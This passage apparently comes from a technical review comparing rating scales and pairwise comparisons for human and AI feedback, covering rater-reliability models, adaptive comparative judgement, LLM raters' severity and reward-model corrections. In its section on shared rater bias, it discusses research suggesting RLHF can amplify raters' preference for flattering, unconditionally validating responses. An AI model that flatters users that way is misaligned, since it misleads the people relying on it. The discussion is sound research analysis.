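Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, tested these models on two sets of human comparisons. In one, raters chose the older of two faces, and the correct order came from the actual ages of the people pictured. In the other, they chose the harder of two reading passages, and the correct order came from standard reading levels. The researchers' own method, BoRaEM, uses the same equation as the heterogeneous model but fits it with a different algorithm. The percentages are the share of pairs that each model's scores put in the correct order.

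| | Faces | Reading passages |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 9,150 | 472 |
| Raters | 4,091 | 624 |
| Comparisons | 250,249 | 11,763 |
| Bradley-Terry | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| Heterogeneous Bradley-Terry | 79.20% | 69.53% |
| BoRaEM | 79.21% | 69.59% |

Adding rater parameters improved results by about 0.2 percentage points for the faces and between 1.5 and 2 points for the passages. The gain for the faces may be small because the dataset's makers had already removed people who failed on pairs with large age gaps. Rater parameters may therefore add little when a project already screens its raters well.

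Shejole and colleagues then added artificial bad raters to the face data, up to 44.4% of the total. Some chose at random, some always favoured one side of the screen and some gave reversed answers. The plain Bradley-Terry model became much less accurate as the share of bad raters grew. BoRaEM and the heterogeneous model did best throughout, followed by Crowd-BT. This is good evidence that these models protect against serious abuse, though real spammers may be less regular than simulated ones.

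The researchers also tested two models designed for particular biases. FactorBT mixes the usual Bradley-Terry probability with one that depends on irrelevant features, such as an item's position on the screen. BARP adds a term for each rater's bias towards known groups of items:

P(j chooses A over B) = logistic[(s_A − s_B) + bⱼ(d_A − d_B)]

where bⱼ is the strength of the rater's bias and d describes how it affects an item's group. If A and B belong to the same group, the second term is zero. Without artificial spammers, both models did slightly better than plain Bradley-Terry, but BARP deteriorated badly when spammers joined, because it has no parameter for carelessness. An analyst therefore needs some idea of how the raters go wrong before choosing a model.

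Theory also supports modelling reliability. When two responses are nearly equal, the information in a comparison is proportional to γ², so four choices by a rater with γ = 0.5 provide about as much information as one by a rater with γ = 1. The plain model counts all of them equally. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that when reliability differs between raters, a model that estimates each rater's reliability gives more precise scores than one that assumes all raters are equally reliable. The proof requires the first model to be correct and the number of comparisons to be large. It doesn't guarantee a benefit when each rater makes only a few choices. In the simulations by Shejole and colleagues, spreading the same number of comparisons over more raters made all the methods less accurate, and Crowd-BT's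 accuracy fell faster than BoRaEM's.

A more basic difficulty is that all these models measure a rater's reliability by agreement with a common set of scores. This makes sense for judgments of age, which have a true answer. But when raters judge poems or conversational style, a careful person with unusual tastes may get a low γ. In Bradley's pork test, one judge liked best the diet that the other strongly disliked, and a reliability model could treat either judge's answers as reversed. Xie and colleagues limit their method to tasks with a true answer, such as judging how hard a delivery route is, which excludes much of the feedback on language models.

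### Comparative judgement in education

Examiners have long had to choose between the two approaches. In comparative judgement, teachers read pairs of essays and say which is better, and a pairwise model turns their choices into a scale. *Rubric Rating with MFRM versus Randomly Distributed Comparative Judgment* (Sims, Cox and colleagues, 2020) is the closest parallel to the choice facing AI developers, because it compares this method with rubric marks analysed by a many-facet Rasch model. Experienced and novice raters used both methods on essays by learners of English. Comparative judgement proved a workable alternative when combined with anchored essays, whose known scores provide the link to an established standard that comparisons alone lack.

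This finding suggests that comparisons can replace a carefully corrected rating system for some purposes, but not that they are more accurate. Some supporters of comparative judgement go further and claim that it is more reliable than ordinary marking. In one exercise, 23 teachers and examiners ranked 564 geography essays with a reported reliability of 0.97. Like much of the evidence for this claim, the figure comes from adaptive comparative judgement, in which software uses earlier results to choose the next pair. The software tends to pair essays with similar scores, because a close comparison is more informative than an obvious one.

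Adaptive pairing can make the scores look more reliable than they are. Suppose four essays are equally good, so that every choice is a coin toss. After the first round, an adaptive program compares the two winners with each other and the two losers with each other. One essay must then finish with two wins and one with two losses, and no result contradicts that order. If the program had instead paired each winner with the loser it had not yet faced, there would have been a one-in-four chance that both losers won. Each essay would then have one win and one loss, correctly suggesting that they are equally good.

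The usual statistic is scale separation reliability:

reliability = (variance of the estimated scores − average squared standard error) / variance of the estimated scores

If adaptive pairing spreads the scores too far apart, the formula counts the extra spread as real differences between essays. *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, by Kinnear, Jones and Davies, describes a second common measure, split-halves reliability. The analyst divides the judges into two groups, estimates scores separately from each group's choices and checks how well the two sets of scores agree. This test is stricter if neither group's results influenced the pairs shown to the other.

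In 2015, the assessment researcher Tom Bramley ran simulations and found substantial inflation of the reliability figure. Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, then compared adaptive with non-adaptive pairing on real exam essays. They also had judges compare every possible pair in a subset of the essays, to measure how far the adaptive method had stretched the scale. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement* recounts the dispute that followed and the software team's attempt to fix the algorithm. According to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024), one company made its pairing less adaptive because of these concerns, and the largest comparative judgement platform stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme. The paper also warns that the bias can affect the order of the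 items as well as the reliability figure, and that current corrections don't remove it.

Adaptive pairing can still be useful. Chen and colleagues used a method that chooses both the next pair and the rater who will judge it, and reached 90% of the best accuracy at 3% of the labeling cost. They measured accuracy against known answers, so an inflated reliability statistic could not have produced the result. A feedback project without known answers could set aside some randomly chosen pairs and test its scores on those.

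### Biases that all raters share

Rater parameters describe how people differ from one another. If every rater has the same bias, there is no difference to estimate.

Without benchmark ratings, a many-facet model can't detect a severity that all the raters share. Comparisons avoid this problem, but a shared taste biases both methods. Suppose every rater unconsciously adds 0.5 logits to a response that flatters the user. A flattering response with a true quality of 0 will then beat a plain one with a true quality of 0.3 in 55% of comparisons, and the many-facet model will also place it 0.2 logits higher. Adding more raters with the same taste would make these estimates more precise without removing the bias.

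Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that people who spend long periods labeling distressing material under pressure may come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling, and there is little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot responses.

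Their argument about aggregation is sound whether or not the hypothesis is true. If a fraction f of judgements come from raters in the altered state, and that state raises the probability of choosing a response by δ, the overall probability becomes

p = p₀ + fδ

where p₀ is the probability without the bias. In one of their examples, 20% of judgements are affected and δ is 0.15. A response that would have won 50% of the time now wins 53%, and a reward model that fits this exactly will score it 0.12 logits too high relative to its rival. The number of raters doesn't appear in the equation, so hiring more of them under the same conditions leaves the shift in place.

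Shared conditions also make the shift harder to measure. If raters work in groups of 200 and their judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1, then 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The 0.1 is illustrative, since nobody has measured this correlation for RLHF raters.

RLHF could then amplify the bias. If training finds the best balance between reward and the penalty for changing the language model, an error of Δr in the reward gap multiplies the odds of the favoured response by e^(Δr/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.1, an error of 0.12 makes the odds about 3.3 times as high. In practice, the effect also depends on how the model is trained and what other responses it could give.

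Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose ways to test the idea. If it is right, raters should prefer validating responses more as their exposure to distressing content grows, and the trained model's excess warmth should appear mainly in conversations about distress or loneliness. Testing the first prediction requires records of who judged what and when, which AI companies rarely publish. A company could also give the same pairs of responses to rested raters and to raters at the end of a difficult shift. If the idea is right, the bias would differ between the groups, so a rater or group parameter could detect it.

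Replacing people with a language model doesn't solve the problem. Jiao, Song and Lee (2025) compared ten language models in *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model* and found that their rater effects differ. A project that uses only one model has nothing to compare it with, and every preference of that model becomes a bias shared by all its judgments. Benchmark responses with trusted scores can expose this bias in either format, as long as the people who set the scores don't have it too.

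## Differences in how raters use a scale

Correcting for severity doesn't remove differences in scale use. Some raters keep to the middle of a scale (centrality), while others often use its ends (extremity). A rater who keeps to the middle marks good outputs too low and bad ones too high, so adding the same amount to all of that rater's marks can't correct the problem. Pairwise choices avoid it because raters pick the better output without using a scale.

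### Thresholds that belong to one rater

Uto and Ueno's model captures scale use by giving each rater a separate set of thresholds. Eckes and Jin (2021), in *Measuring Rater Centrality Effects in Writing Assessment*, use a model that gives each rater one extra number, ω:

ln[P(k) / P(k − 1)] = θ − β − α − ωτₖ

Here θ is the writer's proficiency, β is the difficulty of the marking criterion, α is the rater's severity and τₖ is a threshold that all raters share. If ω is above 1, the rater's thresholds are further apart than average, so the middle categories cover a wider range and an essay has to be very good or very bad to be placed in the highest or lowest category. If ω is below 1, the thresholds are closer together and the rater uses those two categories more often.

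Eckes and Jin applied this model to the German essays described earlier, which 18 raters marked from 2 to 5. The shared thresholds were at −2.95, −0.07 and 3.02. Raters 4 and 18 had similar severities, but rater 4's ω was 1.27 and rater 18's was 0.82. The table shows the model's predictions for a weak essay at −3 logits and a strong one at 3, with both raters' severity and the criterion's difficulty set to 0.

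| Mark | Weak essay, rater 4 | Weak essay, rater 18 | Strong essay, rater 4 | Strong essay, rater 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | 3% | 2% |
| 4 | 4% | 2% | 68% | 37% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 29% | 62% |

Raters 4 and 18 would both give the two essays an average of 3.5, but rater 4 would put them 1.5 marks apart and rater 18 would put them 2.2 marks apart.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reverse this relationship in one sentence, which links avoiding the end categories to closely spaced thresholds. But the index they use is the standard deviation of a rater's thresholds, and they correctly interpret a large value as centrality. Their model estimates every threshold separately for each rater, six on a 7-point scale, and they warn that many of the estimates come from small samples. A single ω per rater needs less data, but it can describe only an even stretching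 or squeezing of the scale.

Among the 18 raters, ω ranged from 0.69 to 1.44. In a second study with 12 raters and 206 learners, it ranged from 0.80 to 1.32. Centrality correlated with severity at −0.52 in the first study but not significantly in the second, so a rater's severity is a poor predictor of how they use the scale.

Adding ω barely changed the learners' scores overall. In the first study, the scores with and without it had a correlation of 0.997. But learners moved an average of four places in the ranking of 307, and one moved 24. If a course admitted the top 20, three of the people admitted would be different. The choice of model therefore matters, but the learners' true proficiency is unknown, so these shifts don't show that the new ranking is more accurate. Four categories leave raters little room to differ, so the effect may be larger in AI feedback projects that use 7-point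 or 100-point scales.

The study also tested whether analysts can detect centrality without a special model. Infit, the fit statistic introduced earlier, is supposed to be low for raters who keep to the middle of the scale. But its correlation with ω was −0.55 in the first study and −0.41 in the second, where it wasn't statistically significant. The standard deviation of a rater's thresholds correlated more strongly with ω, at 0.72 and 0.99. An analyst who checks only infit could therefore miss raters who avoid the ends of the scale.

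Converting ratings into comparisons doesn't remove the effect of centrality, because a rater who favors the middle of the scale gives more essays the same mark, and these become ties. Suppose one essay is at 1 logit and another is at 3. Under the model above, rater 4 would give them the same mark 50% of the time, and rater 18 would do so 32% of the time. In a direct comparison with no option to tie, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that either rater would choose the better essay 88% of the time.

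### Nine language models on a human scale

Language models also differ from people in how they use rating scales. Sachdeva and Boudol placed nine models on the human scale of the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. They fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from human ratings, then estimated only the models' severities and thresholds, using 70 comments that had each received more than 200 human judgements.

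A higher rating in this corpus means a more hateful comment, so a rater with low severity is quick to call comments hateful.

| Language model | Severity (logits) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.26 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −0.40 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.49 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.54 |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.71 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −0.76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | below −1.1 |

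All nine models had a lower severity than the median human rater. For a rater with a severity of −0.76, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers are about 2.1 times as high as for a rater with a severity of 0. In a larger set of 33 models, more capable models tended to be less likely to rate content as hateful, with a correlation of 0.52 between severity and a general index of capability.

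These severities partly depend on the prompt. When the researchers reversed the order of the questions, most models became less likely to call comments hateful, though the change was statistically significant only for the four least capable models. GPT-OSS 120B changed most; its odds of choosing the more hateful answer fell by almost half. Asking one question at a time moved MiniMax M2.5's severity from −0.40 to −1.03. A correction estimated with one prompt may therefore be wrong for another.

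A single severity score for each rater also hides differences between questions. Relative to their own overall severity, all nine models were more likely to say a comment contained hate speech, but generally less likely to call it dehumanizing, violent or genocidal. For example, one comment used profanity to tell an immigrant to learn the local language. About 65% of people called it dehumanizing, compared with 22% of the models. People and models agreed that another comment, about disabled people, was violent, but 75% of people also called it genocidal, compared with 11% of the models. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models interpret the most serious questions more literally. They also think safety training may explain why the models apply the "hate speech" label so broadly.

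The researchers then built a separate scale from the models' ratings of 5,990 comments, without using the human scores. The rank correlation between the comments' scores on the two scales was 0.916. If the two sets of scores were jointly normal, the scales would put about 87% of pairs of comments in the same order. But the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide were much further apart on the models' scale. So the scales agreed better on which of two comments was more hateful than on distances at the hateful end.

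The models' answers to some questions also had disordered thresholds, where the threshold for a higher category is below the one for a lower category. Suppose a question has three answers, with a threshold of 1 between the lowest and middle answers and −1 between the middle and highest. A comment with a score of 0 then has a 42% chance of the lowest answer, 16% of the middle one and 42% of the highest. The middle answer isn't the most likely at any score, so it doesn't represent a distinct level of hatefulness.

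The thresholds were in the right order for sentiment, respect, humiliation and attacking or defending a group. Insults and status each had one step out of order. The thresholds for dehumanization, violence and genocide had no clear order.

Checking agreement between the models would not have revealed most of this, because raters who all jump from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" at the same point agree perfectly, even though none of them uses the answers in between. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.723 for dehumanization and 0.758 for violence, higher than for people answering the same questions. For genocide it was only 0.547, which was some warning of a problem. The alphas come from the set of 70 comments and the thresholds from the larger set, so the comparison isn't exact.

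Merging categories, as was done for the corpus's human raters, would probably help with language model raters too, but researchers would have to recheck the thresholds for each new group of raters.

### Offsets and slopes in reward scores

Reward models usually have one set of scores for everyone, even if the people who supplied the feedback use scales differently. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, tests a correction for this on the PRISM dataset, in which people from 75 countries rated chatbot responses from 0 to 100. Raj first trained a reward model on the whole group's preferences, then fitted a straight line from its scores to each person's ratings:

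rating = a·r + b + noise

where r is the reward model's score, b is the rater's offset and a is the rater's slope. A lenient rater has a high offset. A rater who spreads ratings widely has a steep slope, and one who keeps them close together has a shallow slope.

Lines fitted to only a few ratings are unreliable, so PEBS moves each rater's values towards the group average, a method called shrinkage. The weight on the rater's own estimate is

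w = τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² is how much raters truly vary and V is the uncertainty in this rater's estimate. For offsets in PRISM, τ² is about 116, and V is about 552 divided by the number of ratings. Suppose a rater's own estimate is 20 points above average. With 6 ratings, w is 0.56 and the method uses an offset 11 points above average. With 60 ratings, w is 0.93 and it uses 18.5 points.

Raj measured how well each method predicted held-out ratings from 1,394 people. The error is the root mean squared difference between predicted and actual ratings, in points on the 100-point scale.

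| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Reward model without correction | 27.13 |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
| A separate line with shrinkage (PEBS) | 23.33 |

PEBS reduced the error by 8.6% compared with using one line for all raters. Correcting only the offsets reduced it by 7.5%, while correcting only the slopes reduced it by 0.7%. So PEBS mainly corrects for differences in severity, which pairwise comparisons already cancel.

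The method also made predictions worse for 28% of the raters, and it needed at least five ratings from a person to beat the shared line. When Raj held out whole conversations, the improvement fell to 5.9%, while a rival method that groups similar users improved predictions by 8.1% on the same test. PEBS did about as well on PluriHarms, a set of harm ratings from 100 people, as in the main PRISM test.

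The correction had no effect on pair accuracy, which was 68.34% both before and after. The reason is simple algebra. If one rater judges responses A and B, the difference between the corrected scores is

(a·r_A + b) − (a·r_B + b) = a(r_A − r_B)

The offset cancels. The slope doesn't, but any positive slope leaves the sign of the difference unchanged, so the same response wins. (One rater's slope was slightly negative, but this didn't change the measured accuracy.)

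Slopes do affect how confident the predictions are, as rater discrimination does in the heterogeneous Bradley-Terry model.

This algebra contradicts Raj's explanation of another result. The correction reduced the average Bradley-Terry loss by 5.7%, although the median change was close to zero. Raj attributes the gain to a minority of users with unusual values of β on hard pairs, but β is the offset. As long as the loss applies the same rater's line to both responses, offsets can't change it, so the gain must come from slopes. A few pairs could account for most of it. For example, if the reward model puts the wrong response 3 logits ahead, the loss is 3.05. A rater slope of 0.5 reduces that lead to 1.5 logits and the loss to 1.70.

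A slope estimated from ratings also may not be the right one for predicting choices. It reflects how widely someone spreads their ratings, while the Bradley-Terry model requires a measure of how reliably they pick the better response. A person who only gives ratings between 40 and 60 may choose just as consistently as someone who uses the whole scale.

PEBS reduced error by only 0.5% on MultiPref, where people marked their preferences on a five-point scale, although Raj's formula predicted a reduction of 18%. Raj attributes the gap to the formula's assumption that the data are normally distributed, which doesn't hold for these answers. Another possible reason is that comparing two responses already cancels out the rater's severity, leaving less for an offset to correct.

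In a further test, the error more than doubled for two of the language models used to build reward models, Llama-3-8B and Yi-1.5-34B. This test used HelpSteer2, which doesn't identify its raters, and treated the dataset's five quality ratings, such as coherence and verbosity, as if they came from five raters, so it didn't involve differences between people. Both reward models gave very similar coherence scores to different responses, which may have made the slopes hard to estimate. With real raters, PEBS reduced the error for all three reward models that Raj tested on both PRISM and PluriHarms.

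Pair accuracy is fixed only while the reward model stays the same. Raj used the corrected rewards to relabel preference pairs and trained new language models on the relabeled pairs. Accuracy on pairs from people not seen in training rose by 8.8 percentage points for one model and 12.9 for another. The first result comes from a single training run, and the second is an average of seven runs.

### When theory favours comparisons

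*Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examines how well a learner can choose the best action in each situation, such as the best response to each prompt, from a fixed set of human judgements. It assumes that ratings distort the true reward, so that a better response still gets a higher rating on average, but the gaps between ratings can be smaller or larger than the gaps in true reward.

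In the main example, true rewards are between 0 and 1, and the average rating is the square of the reward. Responses worth 0.1 and 0.2 therefore get average ratings of 0.01 and 0.04, so a gap of 0.1 shrinks to 0.03. If the noise stayed the same, telling them apart would take about 11 times as many ratings. In the hardest cases, the reward lost by choosing worse responses falls no faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of ratings. At that rate, halving the loss takes 16 times as much data. If people instead make comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true rewards, the loss falls at least as fast as n^(−1/2). At that rate, halving it takes four times as much data.

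Learning from ratings can fail more badly if the data cover some responses poorly and the noise produces more extreme ratings than the learner expects. Ji and colleagues prove that a standard cautious method can then keep choosing bad responses however much data it has. A learner that knows the exact shape of the noise avoids this failure, but the distortion still slows learning.

These results compare distorted ratings with undistorted comparisons, so they favour comparisons from the start. Ji and colleagues therefore also consider people whose choices follow the same distorted rewards as their ratings. For two responses whose average ratings are between 0 and 1, they prove that

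ratings needed / comparisons needed < 0.25σ²

where σ² measures the noise in the ratings. If σ² is 1, which is a lot of noise on such a short scale, ratings need less than a quarter as many judgements. Comparisons have no proven advantage here, and ratings need fewer judgements whenever σ² is 4 or less.

This second result depends on the units. With rewards between 0 and 1 logit, the better response has at most a 73% chance of winning each comparison, so each comparison provides little information. People who recognised the better response more reliably would need fewer comparisons.

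Ji and colleagues infer from the practical success of comparisons that they are probably less biased and noisy than ratings. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because that success may also reflect how much data developers had or which methods they tuned most carefully. Their theory also assumes that everyone distorts ratings in the same way, so it doesn't cover a group in which some people avoid the ends of the scale and others don't.

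In the crowdsourcing experiments in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), Nihar Shah and colleagues similarly found that comparisons were usually faster to collect and less noisy than scores. But comparisons carry less information, so they are better only if the reduction in noise makes up for that loss. The pilot study that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues recommend is a practical way to check whether it does.

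*Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Jingyan Wang and Nihar Shah, 2018) proves that scores can be useful beyond the order each rater gives, even if raters use scales in unknown and arbitrary ways. In its example, two raters each score one of two responses, and a coin toss decides who gets which. Each rater's scores rise with quality, but nothing else is known about how they use the scale. Since neither rater sees both responses, there is no order to use, and someone who ignores the scores can only guess which response is better.

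The scores still help. Let d be the difference between them, and choose the response with the higher score with probability

½[1 + d / (1 + d)]

For example, suppose a harsh rater would give the better response a 4 and the worse one a 3, while a lenient rater would give them a 9 and a 7. If the harsh rater scores the better response and the lenient rater scores the worse one, the scores are 4 and 7, and the rule chooses correctly 12.5% of the time. If they swap, the scores are 9 and 3, and the rule chooses correctly 92.9% of the time. The average is 52.7%, slightly better than guessing. Choosing the higher score would be right 50% of the time.

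The rule works because the difference is larger when the higher score belongs to the better response. This is true for any two raters whose scores rise with quality, as long as the assignment is random. The advantage can be tiny, so estimating how each rater uses the scale is usually far more informative when a project has enough linkage. But the result shows that keeping only the order of the scores loses information even when raters' scale use is completely unknown.

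### Forced choice in personality tests

Psychologists have tried replacing ratings with choices in the forced-choice questionnaires described earlier. They use the term "response styles" for habits such as picking extreme answers or agreeing with everything. In the University of Illinois' *New research points to better way to assess noncognitive abilities* (2023), the researcher Bo Zhang explains that these habits can make groups hard to compare. For example, Zhang says respondents in Asian cultures are more likely than those in Western cultures to choose non-extreme answers.

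Forced choice removes the scale, and it also makes it harder to fake a good impression if the two statements sound equally flattering. But Zhang adds that the format is often less reliable than ratings and often harder for people to answer.

*Controlling for Response Biases in Self-Report Scales* (Kreitchmann, Abad and colleagues, 2019) compares changing the question format with changing the statistical model. Psychology students answered the same 60 statements as ratings and as 30 forced choices. The researchers scored the ratings once with a model that ignored response styles and once with a model that included separate latent traits for agreeing with everything and for giving socially desirable answers.

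Ignoring response styles gave the worst evidence of validity overall, but neither modelling them nor using forced choice was clearly the better solution. Modelling them made openness a better predictor of university entrance grades, and a considerably better one than the forced-choice scores did. However, the social desirability trait seemed to absorb part of agreeableness, so the correction may have removed some of what the questionnaire was meant to measure. The forced-choice scores for conscientiousness were more strongly related to grades, in line with earlier research. Forced-choice scores were considerably less reliable, though, partly because 60 statements produce 60 ratings but only 30 choices. Only 85 students reported their grades, so the evidence about grades is limited.

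*Investigating the Normativity of Trait Estimates From Multidimensional Forced-Choice Data* (Frick, Brown and Wetzel, 2021) tests Thurstonian IRT, a model that estimates trait levels from forced choices. In simulations, the model worked when the questionnaire paired statements that point in opposite directions on their traits, but it was less precise than ratings. With real respondents, forced choices predicted outside criteria as well as true-or-false answers did, but agreed less with other measures of the same traits. Frick and colleagues caution that this comparison may favour the older formats, because the other measures used rating scales. Someone who likes extreme answers will give them on any rating scale, which can make two scales agree for reasons unrelated to the trait.

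Fisher, Robie and colleagues (2019) report a much less encouraging result in *Criterion-related Validity of Forced-Choice Personality Measures*. They scored forced-choice questionnaires with both classical methods and Thurstonian IRT, then compared the scores with job performance. Across 11 samples, the average correlation was 0.38 for classical scoring and 0.00 for Thurstonian IRT. The samples were small, with 613 people in total, but both methods used the same format, so the gap must come from the scoring. Thurstonian IRT fixes a known statistical problem, but it can still produce less useful scores.

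Personality tests aren't a close match for AI feedback. People describing themselves have a reason to look good, which matters less when they judge a chatbot's answer. On forced-choice tests, people also compare different traits in themselves, while raters of AI outputs usually compare two responses on the same quality. Still, these studies give little reason to assume that choices are more valid just because they remove response styles. They also show that the information lost by using choices can lower reliability.

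### Graded comparisons bring scale use back

Graded comparisons recover some of that information. Lingel, Bürkner and colleagues (2025) note that such comparisons should give more reliable scores than simple choices, but people again have to decide what the points on the scale mean.

Suppose raters choose from "B is much better", "B is slightly better", "A is slightly better" and "A is much better". A model with rater-specific scale use is then

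ln[P(k) / P(k − 1)] = (s_A − s_B) − ωτₖ

where s_A and s_B are the responses' scores. The rater's severity has cancelled, but the thresholds are back. If raters 4 and 18 used this scale with the thresholds they had for essays, the percentages in the earlier table would still apply, with the gap between the responses in place of essay quality. When A is 3 logits better, rater 4 says "much better" 29% of the time and rater 18 says it 62% of the time. But they choose A, whether slightly or much better, 97% and 98% of the time. Their scale use affects the reported strength of preference far more than the choice itself.

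Evidence from personality tests is consistent with this. *Moving beyond Likert and Traditional Forced-Choice Scales* (2024), by Bo Zhang, Jing Luo and Jian Li, compares forced choices and ratings with two, four and five answer options. With two options, ratings were more reliable than forced choices. With four or five, both formats had similarly good reliability. A moderate tendency towards extreme answers returned when forced choices had four options. With five options, forced choices showed weak tendencies towards both extreme and middle answers.

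Graded choices were still less affected by response styles than ratings with the same number of options, though people found graded choices more demanding. The researchers recommend graded choices with five options when extreme responding is a concern. In AI feedback, correcting for the remaining differences between raters would require recording who made each comparison and collecting enough graded answers from each person to estimate their thresholds.

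## Whether choices show how much better a response is

Unlike graded comparisons, plain choices don't record how strongly a rater prefers a response, so a pairwise model has to infer strength from how consistently people choose the same one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 90% win rate means a lead of 2.2 logits, and a 99% win rate means a lead of 4.6. This inference works if people disagree only because the two responses are close in value.

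Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, describe two pairs for which it fails. In the first pair, the responses differ only by an obvious spelling mistake. In the second, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly everyone picks the better response in both pairs. If 99 out of 100 raters do so each time, the model gives each correction a value of 4.6 logits, although any developer would leave many typos in place to remove one dangerous error. If only 80% of raters recognise the medical error, the model even puts the corrections in the wrong order, because it gives the medical correction 1.4 logits, less than a third of the value of correcting the typo.

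Thurstone raised a similar problem in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, warning that differences people notice equally often are not always equal, even psychologically. His full equation allows for this because the noise can differ from pair to pair. The win rate shows how easily people recognise the better response, which may have little to do with how much the improvement matters.

### A theorem about ordinal feedback

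Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method using only ordinal comparisons can select the most preferred model for every set of models and every preference. Such a method receives prompts, pairs of responses and the better response in each pair, then selects from the models that the developer could feasibly train.

The proof uses only two models and two prompts. Suppose model 1 gives the better answer to a medical question, and model 2 writes the better poem. One developer prefers model 1 because they care more about the medical question, while another prefers model 2 because they care more about the poem. Both agree on which response to each prompt is better, so they label every comparison the same way. A method that uses only these labels must therefore return the same model to both developers, which is the wrong model for one of them. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't help, because the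 developers would agree on those too.

The proof assumes that labels contain no noise, so there are no choice frequencies to learn from. It also assumes that the developer has a single preference over whole models that satisfies four standard axioms of decision theory (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence). These axioms imply that a model's value is the sum, over all prompts, of the average reward of its responses. Each prompt's arbitrary constant still does not affect which model is preferred, but the rewards need a common unit so that the developer can weigh a gain on one prompt against a loss on another.

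Finally, the proof requires a trade-off. If the developer could train a model that gave both the better medical answer and the better poem, comparisons would be enough to identify it. Whitfill and Slocum argue that trade-offs are common because a model has limited capacity and training keeps it close to its starting point. They tracked 100 validation examples while training a model with DPO, and 27% had a higher loss than at the start. This fits their argument, although overfitting could also raise the loss.

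Trade-offs also arise within a single prompt when the outcome is uncertain. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes a choice between a safe action and a risky one that leads to a win or a loss. People prefer the win to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to the loss, whatever the win is worth. But the risky action is the better choice only if the win is worth at least 10. That would be the threshold if, for example, the safe outcome were worth 0, the loss were worth −10, and a win and a loss were equally likely. A developer faces the same problem when choosing between a language model that is always adequate and one that is usually excellent but occasionally terrible.

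In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) study how much value a developer can lose. They treat a language model as a collection of strategies, and training as learning which strategy to use for which prompts. Some prompts have to share a strategy because the model can't distinguish all of them. The table gives values that fit one of their examples.

| Prompt | Direct answer | Answer with checks | Unusual method |
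|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 2.7 | 1 |

The answer with checks has the highest total but does not rank first on any prompt. Standard RLHF in effect gives each strategy one point for every rival it beats on each prompt. The direct answer therefore wins with 4 points, compared with 3 for the answer with checks and 2 for the unusual method.

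Zhao and colleagues prove that even with unlimited, noiseless comparisons, the best available model can outperform the chosen one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This is a worst case, and ordinary training goals may cause much less trouble. They also paired two correct answers to each of 50 reasoning questions, one that included a review of its own steps and one that didn't. Gemini 2.0 Pro, acting as the annotator, usually preferred the direct answer. Comparisons may therefore discourage checking, but the evidence is limited because no people took part and a shorter answer is a reasonable choice when both are correct.

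### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum asked labelers to choose the better response and state the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. Money has a meaningful unit, since an improvement worth $5 is worth as much as five improvements worth $1. Nobody paid, but the researchers cite evidence that real and hypothetical payments usually give broadly similar results. In one example, a labeler put a value of 6.34 on replacing a spreadsheet error message with a proper list of data structures. Replacing an accurate explanation of "nuclear family" with a more formal and informative one got a value of only 0.13.

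Five labelers judged more than 25,000 items and reported that stating an amount added about 6–10% to the time per label. On a small separate set, they agreed with one another about 67% of the time. The researchers divided each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation to put everyone on a similar scale. This works if all the labelers had a similar mix of pairs. But no two labelers judged the same item in the training data, so a labeler who names large sums looks the same as one whose pairs really differed more.

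The researchers trained one language model on the choices with DPO and another on the amounts people were willing to pay with a regression version of DPO. On held-out data, the second model's squared error was 55.92% lower. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that the amounts contain information that Bradley-Terry does not capture. But they measured the error against willingness to pay, which the second model was trained to predict.

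The units alone could explain much of the gap. Suppose three improvements are worth 1, 2 and 3, and a model trained on choices estimates them at 2, 4 and 6. Its estimates are exactly proportional to the true values, but its mean squared error is 4.67. A model that predicts 2 for every improvement has an error of only 0.67, even though its predictions give no information about the improvements' relative size. The researchers rescaled the amounts to match the typical spread of Bradley-Terry scores, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. The correlation between predicted gaps and stated amounts would have been a fairer measure.

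Another of their experiments gives better evidence because it tests both methods against a separate judgement. Labelers compared two models that differed on only three prompts, giving a choice and an amount for each prompt and then an overall preference between the models. Across 401 cases, training on amounts selected a model that the labeler liked at least as much as the alternative 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for training on choices. Choices were usually enough, but amounts helped a great deal in the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, succeeding 91.7% of the time compared with 33.3% for choices. The result may be somewhat optimistic, because labelers could have made their overall preference match the sum of the amounts they had just given. The researchers had also piloted several designs and expanded this one after it showed promise.

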